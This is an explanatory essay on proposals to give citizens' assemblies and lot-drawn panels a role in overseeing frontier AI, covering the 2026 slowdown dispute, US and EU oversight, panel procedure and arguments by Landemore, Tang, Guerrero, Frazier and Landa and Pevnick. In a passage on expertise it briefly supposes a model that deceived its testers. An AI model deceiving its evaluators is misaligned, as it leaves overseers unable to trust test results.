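# Citizens' assemblies and lot-drawn panels in the oversight of frontier AI

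## Who oversees frontier AI now, and how a lot-drawn panel works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, often 100 to 200, chosen by lottery to hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and vote on proposals. Choosing people by lottery instead of electing or appointing them is called sortition. A lot-drawn panel is any body of citizens chosen this way, whatever its size or powers. Governments have convened many of them. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes the method, cites a count by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to infrastructure. In 2026 political theorists, a former minister and legal scholars proposed giving such panels a say over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a few companies build. Their proposals came during a public dispute about who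 should have that say.

### The dispute of September 2026

The dispute began inside the companies. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both firms of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed. Many of their staff already did. In July, 1,134 laboratory employees had signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

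Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) describes Amodei's three-part plan. Anthropic would immediately give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Those countries would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses would be the easiest, shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors would be harder still.

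Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the president sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Garekar thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely until a serious incident forces action.

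Others disputed that the companies needed help. David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, told them in a post that Hendrix quotes to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they could slow down tomorrow if their unreleased models frightened them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also thought that making AI safe was the companies' duty, not Congress's. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, would instead prefer existing regulators to use the powers they have. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, and that monitors without that backing end up captured by the industry they watch.

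Three months later, the two leading companies were sharing data on how fast their models improve but still disagreed about when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (December 8, 2026).

### Who holds authority in December 2026

For most decisions, the companies do. They choose what to train, how quickly, and when to release it.

The US government gained a role in oversight on June 2, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order lets federal agencies vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer volunteers, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models qualify. That decision is based on a classified process for measuring a model's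 cyber capabilities, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes the order's clause disclaiming any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

Developers can formally decline, but officials have put pressure on them in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Conner calls the outcome a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). CNBC reported from two unnamed sources that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied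 that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). These episodes all came before officials finished the framework in August, so they are better evidence of what the executive can do with its other powers than of how the framework operates.

It is hard for outsiders to learn how it operates. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that the White House had not published the text by September. The White House then declined to hand over key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Heath (2026) had objected in June, in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sought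 to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

American states have passed statutes with milder powers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

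In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes all three as transparency laws and argues that they no longer suffice. Amodei proposes a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

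The European Union comes closest to having such a power in statute. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties, such as testing and incident reporting, for makers of the most capable models. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, and Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An amendment that made news this year delayed a different set of duties, those for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

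Congress may yet change how the United States oversees frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would put a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible, but they expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the election.

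These laws and orders all concern disclosure, testing or release. None limits how fast a company may improve its models internally, which is what Amodei, Altman and Musk said they wanted slowed.

### How organisers run a panel

A public authority, or sometimes a company, convenes the panel and puts a question to it. A separate organisation usually runs it, partly to keep it independent of the convener. Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, gives the usual size as 40 to 800 people.

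Organisers recruit a panel in two draws. In the first, they send invitations to thousands of addresses or names chosen at random. Most people do not reply. Those who volunteer give a few facts about themselves, typically age, sex, region and education. Organisers then draw the panel from these volunteers, using quotas so that it matches the population on those traits.

Suppose, as an invented example of the second draw, that organisers send 20,000 invitations to fill 100 seats, and 800 people volunteer. Graduates make up 35% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, so 480 graduates compete for 35 seats while 320 non-graduates compete for 65. A graduate who volunteers has roughly a 7% chance of a seat and a non-graduate about 20%. But 7,000 graduates and 13,000 non-graduates were invited, so both groups get one seat per 200 invitations. The quotas correct for uneven response rates between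 the groups that organisers measure, but not for other differences between people who answer such letters and people who throw them away. With four traits to balance at once, the quotas interact, so organisers generally use software to find combinations of volunteers that meet every quota, then choose among those combinations at random.

Members then need to be able to attend, and the work often takes forty hours or more. Ovadya lists pay, childcare and care for elderly relatives among the costs that a well-run panel covers. Members receive briefing materials and question expert witnesses, companies, campaigners and others with an interest in the result. Whoever chooses the witnesses and writes the briefing has considerable influence, and organisers often give the job to an advisory group drawn from opposing sides.

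Members do most of their talking in small groups, each with a trained facilitator to keep the discussion on the question and stop a few confident people from taking over. Organisers reshuffle the groups between sessions so that members hear from more of the others. Some panels also collect comments from the wider public and share them with members. Towards the end, the members draft recommendations, amend them in full session and vote. The threshold varies, but DemocracyNext describes assemblies as looking for common ground that a supermajority can support, which is more than the simple majority that decides most votes in a legislature. The panel then publishes a report, ideally with the vote on each item and the reasons of those who dissented.

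A one-off panel disbands at that point. A convener can instead hold panels on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter, and choose the exact question shortly before each one begins. This removes the delay between spotting a problem and having people ready to discuss it. Ovadya also describes the model used in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, where a small lot-drawn body chooses the topics and a larger one deliberates on them. The schedule may matter as much as the size of the panel for a technology that changes by the month, because recruiting a panel from scratch takes time.

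### Five degrees of power

Nothing in this procedure determines what happens to the report afterwards. Two panels with the same recruitment, witnesses and vote can differ completely in what their conclusions do. The possibilities run from weak to strong:

1. An opinion. The panel publishes its conclusions and nobody owes it an answer.
2. An opinion with a duty to respond. A government or company must answer the recommendations publicly, with reasons. It remains free to reject them.
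3. A power to delay or refer. The panel can hold up a decision for a set period, or send it to a legislature or a referendum, which then decides.
4. A veto. The panel can stop a decision and needs no other body's agreement to do so, but it cannot put anything in its place.
5. A power to set binding rules. The panel writes requirements that developers must follow.

The first two powers are advisory, meaning others may legally reject the panel's conclusions, while the last two are binding. The third binds only for a time, and its strength depends on how the delay ends. If the delay expires after six months, the developer can then go ahead, but a delay that lasts until the legislature votes becomes a veto if the legislature never votes.

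The scale measures legal power, which can differ a good deal from influence. If a minister promises in advance to adopt whatever a panel recommends, the panel has great influence but is still advisory, because the minister can break the promise. Legal power and influence can also differ when a scheme is voluntary in law but officials have other ways to press a company that declines, as the American framework illustrates. The scale also doesn't measure scope, so a veto over one model's release may matter less than a six-month delay that applies to every new model.

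### Reviewing and directing

Reviewing a developer's work means examining what it has done and reporting on it, while directing the work means deciding what the developer may do next, such as whether it can release a model, start a training run or continue at its present speed. Amodei's September plan included both, with embedded evaluators to review the work and limits on the rate of progress to direct it.

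A recent case involved outside review without the power to enforce. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was given an unusual degree of access to study how far AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The news coverage that followed was uncomfortable for the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite its chief executive's appeal.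 METR could say this publicly but could not make Anthropic slow down. Karpf quotes a harsher judgement from another critic, SE Gyges, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

This distinction is separate from the five degrees. A panel might have a legal right to enter a company's offices and demand documents, which is a binding power, but only be able to advise on whether the company should release its model. Another might see only published material but be able to veto a release. Amodei's aviation model includes both tasks but gives them to different bodies. Testers review, and the government directs based on their findings.

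### Two senses of legitimacy

Writers on citizens' assemblies often ask whether a panel is legitimate, which can mean two things. Normative legitimacy is whether a body has the right to decide, and perceived legitimacy is whether people believe it does. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but cannot establish normative legitimacy, because a popular body may have no right to the power it uses, and a body with the right to decide may be widely distrusted.

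A panel's right to decide is easily confused with public acceptance of its decisions. Ovadya, for instance, says that a panel's democratic legitimacy comes from its representative make-up, which is a claim about its right to decide, but then recommends publicising the members' deliberations through the mass media to maintain democratic legitimacy. Publicity may well lead more people to accept the result, and it may help them scrutinise it. Whether it also gives the panel more right to decide for people who did not take part is a separate question, which favourable polling cannot answer.

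## The case for giving lot-drawn assemblies power over frontier AI

Most of the general argument for giving lot-drawn bodies real power comes from two books, neither of them about AI. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that elections close political office to most people because voters pick candidates who stand out. Landemore would let assemblies of 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lot set agendas and make law, and would link them to the wider public through online consultation and referendums. In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further and would replace elected legislatures with lot-drawn ones.

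Niko Kolodny, reviewing Guerrero's book in Boston Review, describes the federal version of the scheme. Twenty legislatures of 450 people would each handle one policy area, such as water quality. Every year a lottery would fill 150 seats in each, for three-year terms. Advocacy groups and citizens would submit proposals, and members in their second or third year would choose which ones to take up. The whole legislature would then hear from experts, advocates and affected people, deliberate, and vote. Its vote would make law, the strongest of the five degrees of power.

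### Equal chances of office

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being drawn, while an election favours the charismatic and the well connected. It matters to Guerrero that nobody can buy or inherit better odds, even though the odds are low. If Guerrero's lottery drew 3,000 people a year from about 265 million American adults, someone who stayed eligible for sixty years would have about a one in 1,500 chance of ever being called.

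Kolodny points out that an equal chance of being drawn does not give people an equal chance of serving, because they can decline, and three years in a legislature is much harder for the owner of a one-person shop than for an heir with a trust fund. In response, Guerrero proposes paying members at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if that is higher, covering their relocation costs and legally protecting their careers. He rejects compulsory service because nobody can compel people to serve in good faith. Kolodny doubts that money solves the problem for everyone, such as a parent who relies on a grandparent who cannot move.

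The more power a frontier AI panel has, the more people would turn down a seat on it. Many people can spare a few weekends for a panel that gives an opinion, but members of a panel that approves releases would have to be available whenever a company had a model ready, possibly for months at a time.

Kolodny also doubts that equal chances are enough to make a system democratic. A lottery that gave a few eighteen-year-olds life terms in the legislature would give everyone an equal chance, but it would leave almost everybody permanently without control. Even with three-year terms, about 99.997% of citizens would be outside Guerrero's legislatures at any time, with no vote over who sits in them. Guerrero replies that these citizens could still protest, petition, organise and donate. The philosopher Amanda Greene, in a review that Leiter Reports' *Greene on Guerrero on “lottocracy”* (2026) recommends,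 worries that they would have fewer ways to get involved in issues they care about. This loss of control is the main reason other theorists want panels only to advise.

### What a mixed group can find

Landemore's other argument is that diverse groups make better decisions. It draws on a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. This can happen when the best individuals all find much the same things. Suppose a plan for releasing a model has ten serious flaws. Ten leading security engineers with the same training each find the same seven, so together they still find seven. Ten people with very different lives find only two or three each, but if these differ enough, the group finds all ten.

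The theorem depends on its assumptions, one of which is that members recognise a good point when someone else makes it. In the mathematics, this means that they all score solutions the same way. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial once one grants its assumptions, and that it cannot support conclusions about real groups. Landemore's reply, which needs less mathematics, is that nobody knows in advance which experience a political question will call for, so a random draw from the whole population is the safest way to include it.

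That reply is fairly convincing for some questions about AI and weak for others. If a nurse explains what happens on a ward when the software fails, the other members can see why it matters. But a panel may have no way to tell which of two engineers is right about whether a model deceived its testers, however varied its members are.

Kolodny grants that anyone could learn to judge policy given enough time and training. But he doubts that a few years would equip assembly members to evaluate expert testimony independently, citing a figure that 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level. When members' terms end, their successors have to start learning from the beginning. Kolodny also asks why, if Guerrero can identify reliable experts to teach the members, the experts should not simply decide, just as engineers design bridges themselves rather than advising a random group on how to do it.

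One answer is to give the panel only the questions that expertise cannot settle. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a forum post sympathetic to assemblies, separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to two of them, stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to a third, diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. Officials would handle the fourth, choosing the response in an emergency, within limits an assembly had helped to set beforehand.

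The pace of AI does not fit neatly into any of these. A panel that sets the pace has to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster medical research, which is a question of values, but it also has to take a view on the technical question of whether a six-month delay would reduce the danger.

### Money, re-election and captured sources

A member chosen by lot does not have to fund a campaign or win re-election. Guerrero thinks this matters because voters know too little to judge whether their representatives are solving problems, which leaves representatives free to serve the rich and powerful. He calls this capture. Applied to AI, the argument is that a company cannot help to elect the officials who oversee a regulator if those officials are chosen by lot.

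Kolodny replies that the powerful would target the members' sources of information instead. They might capture the experts, and an industry that fears stricter rules could flood the agenda with other proposals. Guerrero also wants each legislature to consult a poll of citizens who have watched five day-long discussions of the final proposals. Kolodny suspects that someone with a stake in the outcome would have mobilised many of the people who had a week free. *A predictable critique of Guerrero’s Lottocracy* (2025), a post on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot, concedes that Kolodny "effectively exploits" Guerrero's assumption that the public cannot represent its own interests without guidance.

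Guerrero proposes several safeguards. Organisers might draw experts at random from a database, and advocates might have to show signatures or endorsements from established groups before addressing the members. A separate assembly of veteran members would oversee both. He would also restrict the rewards that members could take after leaving office. Kolodny seems right to respond that if such restrictions work, they would work on elected politicians too, so they are no argument for a lottery.

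The safeguards are weaker for frontier AI than for water. AI companies hold much of the best evidence about unreleased models, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how little of it an outsider may be able to publish. A database of experts on frontier models would include many people who work for an AI company or own shares in one. Selecting experts from it at random would stop anyone from hand-picking the friendliest, but it would not make those selected independent.

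Michigan offers a partial model in its redistricting commission, whose members are chosen by lot, draw the state's electoral districts and have the final say. The constitutional amendment that created the commission disqualifies political insiders and guarantees it funding and its own lawyers, according to the law professor Samuel Bagenstos in Equality by Lot's *Bagenstos on sortition in the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission*. An AI panel would also need a right to demand documents. Authorisation is a separate problem, because no electorate has approved an AI panel as Michigan's voters approved their commission in a referendum.

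### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, add to these general arguments one that is specific to the AI race. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), published eleven days after Amodei's call to slow down, they ask why the race continues when the chief executives say it is too fast. They see an inner race among American companies and an outer race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the outer race as their main argument against binding rules on the inner one.

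Both races, they argue, resemble a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

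A table with invented numbers shows how this works for two companies. The first number in each cell is what company A gets, and the second is what company B gets.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too, since 4 is more than 3. If B races, A does better by racing, since 2 is more than 0. Both outcomes are stable, so the companies can get stuck racing even though each would prefer that both slow down.

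Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so A does better by slowing down only if *p* is more than two-thirds. This threshold is harder to meet with more competitors. Suppose that A has four rivals, that the slowdown fails if any one of them races, and that each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others. The chance that all four slow down is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which is just below two-thirds.

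A trusted witness can help A in two ways. It can raise *p* by confirming that B has slowed down. It can also reduce A's loss from misplaced trust, because A will learn early that B is racing and can speed up again. If early warning raises A's payoff in that cell from 0 to 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, A needs to believe only that B is a little more than one-third likely to slow down. The witness can do both without giving anyone orders, which is why Landemore and Tang say that the way out is "not coercion but an assurance mechanism".

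This argument depends on A expecting 3 from racing while B slows down. If A instead expects 5, because whoever gets there first wins everything, then racing is better for A whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A witness can't fix that, because a company that knows for certain that its rival has slowed down has even more reason to speed up. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 for racing, and that takes binding power.

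Landemore and Tang deny that either race is a simple prisoner's dilemma, since a temporary lead "might ruin everyone, the leader included". That is plausible if racing is as dangerous as they think. But Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which is the view of someone who gives taking the lead a payoff of 5, and the outer race depends partly on what he and his Chinese counterparts believe. A panel that publicly heard evidence about the dangers might change some minds, but the stag-hunt argument does not show that it would.

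Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs both verification and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But Landemore and Tang object that the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, which gives a rival company little reason to be reassured and a rival government even less. They therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

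Independence would help the assembly's credibility, but the companies, or governments with power over them, would still have to let inspectors into laboratories in both China and the United States. The assembly's members would also depend on those inspectors for the facts. They could check whether the inspectors answered questions and disclosed their interests, and whether the companies withheld evidence. Those checks would have some value to a suspicious rival, but they would not cover a hidden training run. The tools for checking hidden runs also need work. The laboratory employees' declaration in July, quoted in archive.tw's record of remarks by Tang (2026), asks for an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing.

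A witness also needs something definite to report on. The two leading companies still disagree about when to slow down, and honest observation can't settle that, because someone has to choose the threshold. Landemore and Tang's title gives that choice to the people, but the stag-hunt argument by itself supports only giving an assembly the power to review and report. The case for letting it set the pace has to rest on the general arguments about equality and values, which have their own difficulties.

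### A global assembly in three tiers

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) had set out a broader plan, covering what AI is for and what it should never do. It responds to a statement in which more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act but gave the public no role. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), by Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang, had already called for a global citizens' assembly alongside local ones. Landemore now fears there may not be time to start there, and proposes three tiers that run at different speeds.

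In the first, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months and report results by region so that disagreements stay visible. Landemore admits that the people who answer may not be representative of humanity and that the models may distort their answers.

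In the second tier, people would deliberate with each other online, and AI systems would facilitate. The participants would test the first draft and replace parts of it.

In the third tier, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene it, partly so that companies do not end up owning a process they started. The UN already has institutions that could house it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, has published recommendations for the next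 round of that dialogue.

The final text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but which governments and campaigners cite, so violators' reputations suffer. On the scale of five degrees, the text would be an opinion, though a very prominent one. She also asks governments to commit to acting on the results, and a government that did so would be obliged at least to respond to the assembly.

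The comparison with the Declaration fits poorly with Landemore's own timetable. She says such a text gains its weight over decades, yet she wants to start with chatbots because there may be only a few years. States adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the two treaties that turned most of its principles into law came into force only in 1976. Critics could also later reproach governments for breaking their word, because they had voted for the Declaration. Governments would not have voted for a text that a lot-drawn assembly ratified, unless the UN put it to them separately.

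Landemore thinks that countries and companies that refused to take part would still lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. But somebody has to impose those penalties. The United States has more influence over the supply of advanced chips than any other country, and the plan needs its cooperation most. A coalition of smaller countries could withhold credibility from the United States more easily than it could withhold chips.

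### A council that chooses model constitutions

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has a more modest plan with more legal force. It concerns model constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains a model to follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that whoever writes such a document shapes the model, and that a few private actors now hold that power. He thinks Congress is too distrusted to take it over. Meta's earlier experiments also make him doubt the obvious alternatives, a user vote and an expert board. Too few users voted on Facebook's policies, and the company's Oversight Board of lawyers and former policymakers had no direct connection to users.

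His People's AI Constitution Council would work as follows:

1. A lottery selects a representative group of 100 people from across the United States for two-year terms.
2. Before the term begins, members spend three months learning the basics of AI and then the latest thinking on model constitutions. Experts from government and industry compile the materials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, would probably vet them.
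3. AI companies, research organisations and universities submit candidate constitutions. Members of the public can submit one too if they gather 100,000 electronic signatures.
4. CAISI analyses the candidates for missing parts and undue risks, but does not choose among them.
5. The council selects three. It does not draft its own.
6. The federal government makes adherence to one of the three a condition of its AI contracts.
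7. The three remain in force for two years. If new capabilities make one of them inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the council and suggest amendments. The next council can keep, amend or replace what it inherits.

Companies would not have to comply. They could give up the contracts, or sell their other customers models trained to different standards. Frazier expects few to refuse such lucrative business, and thinks large firms and nonprofits would come to prefer models that meet the federal standard.

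The council's choice would therefore bind federal agencies but not developers. Agencies could buy only models that met it, and no other body would have to approve the selection. A developer whose models didn't meet it would lose only the federal government's business, so a company with little federal revenue could ignore it. Frazier's council would have a say over how models behave but not over how fast they improve, since nothing in the plan would stop a company from training a more capable model or using one internally.

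The lottery protects this council from capture less than it seems to. Companies would help to write the training materials and would supply many of the candidate documents. If the council chose the documents that three large developers already use, those developers could qualify without changing them. The signature route lets outsiders submit a candidate, but a group that can collect 100,000 signatures is probably well organised and may be well funded. CAISI would vet the reading, assess the candidates and decide when the council should meet early, which is a lot of influence for a body that answers to the president. Letting members call their own witnesses and reconvene themselves would reduce these risks without much harm to the design.

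### What the polls can support

Advocates of all these schemes can point out that the public wants AI to slow down and the government does not. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national surveys from this year.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Sept. 24–27 | Companies should stop or slow down | 77% | not published | not published |
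| Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News | Jan. 23–26 | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18 | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) uses such figures to argue that a handful of officials have substituted their preferences for the public's will. Quinnipiac found that 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development, and a Wall Street Journal poll found 63% support for a pause while safeguards are put in place. Austin notes that Trump threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. In late September, the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord with the White House that commits the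 companies to regulating themselves.

The gap is too wide to be explained by differences in polling method. Even in the CBS poll, which had the lowest figure, only 7% wanted to speed up. It is much less clear what the public wants done. Quinnipiac and CBS both asked in September what companies should do, and their results differed by 22 points. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac's options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to agree, while CBS gave none. Only 12% chose a complete stop in the CBS poll, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's. Most Republicans in the CBS poll did not want a slowdown.

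None of the five questions mentions a citizens' assembly. A person who wants AI to slow down may want Congress, a regulator, or the companies themselves to slow it, and may dislike leaving the decision to 100 strangers. Frazier, introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), says that polls give only broad indications of how people may judge different proposals. Polls also do not transfer power to anyone. Respondents answer in a few seconds, bear no responsibility for the result, and do not have to say what they would give up for a slower pace.

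Supporters of sortition have another reason to be careful with these numbers. They argue for deliberation on the grounds that people often change their minds after hearing the evidence and each other. If so, an assembly might well conclude that AI should continue at its present speed, and the 77% who told Quinnipiac otherwise would have no more reason to accept that conclusion than to accept the president's.

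## The case for letting panels advise while elected bodies decide

If an assembly concluded that AI should continue at its present speed, the Americans who want it slower could not vote the members out, as they could a senator who took the same position. Several theorists think this difference is reason enough to have lot-drawn panels inform the public and its representatives, and to leave the decision to people voters can remove.

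### Accountability and deference

Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, say that citizens hold elected officials accountable but can only defer to a lot-drawn body. Elections let voters replace a bad office-holder with a better one, and give office-holders who want to keep their jobs a reason to serve voters. Both effects depend on voters judging for themselves, even roughly, what their representatives have done. A lottocracy does not need that judgement. Citizens outside the panel can criticise or protest against a decision, but they have no formal tool against the people who made it.

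Landa and Pevnick present choosing officials by lottery as a trade-off. The wish for re-election leads officials to pander to badly informed voters and look after donors, and a lottery removes those temptations. But the public loses its protection against the worst outcomes, since voters can at least dismiss an elected government that has gone badly wrong.

The contrast is sharpest where lot-drawn bodies have replaced elected ones. If a legislature creates a panel by ordinary statute, voters can elect legislators to repeal it. Landa and Pevnick accept that elected bodies and courts can weaken the deference in this way, but they think some of it remains. A binding AI panel created by an international treaty would be much harder to undo.

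### Equality and capture

Landa and Pevnick grant that a lottery is a perfectly fair way to choose people, but they doubt that it makes the whole system more equal. In elections, wealthy groups gain extra influence by shaping the opinions of voters who have little reason to study the issues, and by rewarding officials who help them between elections. They could still do both under a lottery. If random members of the public made energy law, energy companies would have good reason to try to shape public opinion on climate change.

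Guerrero argues that advertising can sell a candidate's personality but gives people little guidance on the details of a law. Landa and Pevnick answer that interest groups could promote a broad ideology, recruit people to it, and then celebrate and reward the members who voted for it. AI companies would have an unusual advantage here, because many of the people who could be selected already use their products to look things up.

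They worry more about what happens to members after they leave the panel. An elected official who hopes to stay in office can do only so much for a rich backer before voters object. A panel member is leaving anyway, and may never have another chance to gain from such a backer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-month delay would cost a developer $1 billion. A binding panel of 100 can impose the delay with 51 votes, and 60 members lean towards doing so. The developer needs ten of them to change sides. Employing those ten at $500,000 a year each for five years would cost $25 million, which is 2.5% of the cost of the delay. Nobody would have to offer a bribe, because seeing earlier panel members get such jobs could be enough to sway current ones.

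Making the panel advisory lowers these stakes, but perhaps not enough. Even if the panel's support raised the chance of a delay by only ten percentage points, it would cost the developer $100 million on average, four times the cost of the jobs. An advisory panel on frontier AI would therefore also need restrictions on later employment.

Landa and Pevnick consider several defences against this kind of capture. They think members' sense of duty is too weak when each member bears the whole burden of staying honest. Punishing members who abuse their position, as some historical systems did, would deter cautious people from serving, and those who still accepted a seat would differ from the public in ways that demographic quotas can't correct. Forcing people to serve would solve this, but Landa and Pevnick think it restricts freedom too much.

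The third defence is that a panel resembling the public will not pass laws that most of the public would hate. Critics accept this up to a point. But panel members hold office and the rest of the public does not, so members could vote themselves generous pay or do favours for a small interest group.

The length of members' terms creates a further problem. Short terms give lobbyists less time to build relationships, but they leave members dependent on permanent officials who know the subject better and can wait for them to leave. Long terms reduce that dependence but give lobbyists more time. Frazier's council is exposed to both risks, because its members serve two-year terms and a federal agency analyses the documents the council chooses from.

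### What voters can judge

Landa and Pevnick also argue that elections make better use of information. Their argument depends on pivotality, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome. One voter among 150 million has almost no chance of deciding a presidential election, so has little reason to study policy. A legislator has far more influence and more reason to study. But people who have influence and answer to nobody can use it for themselves, as dictators do. Elected officials and members chosen by lot are both pivotal, but only the elected officials are accountable. The argument does not assume that politicians are cleverer than other people.

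They use the same reasoning to answer the claim that varied groups find better solutions, arguing that variety helps only if the members are looking for the best policy.

This can work even if voters don't understand policy, because they can notice whether life has improved and vote accordingly. That gives officials a reason to look for policies that succeed. Landa and Pevnick even suggest that voters who ignore policy debates and judge by results may get better policies.

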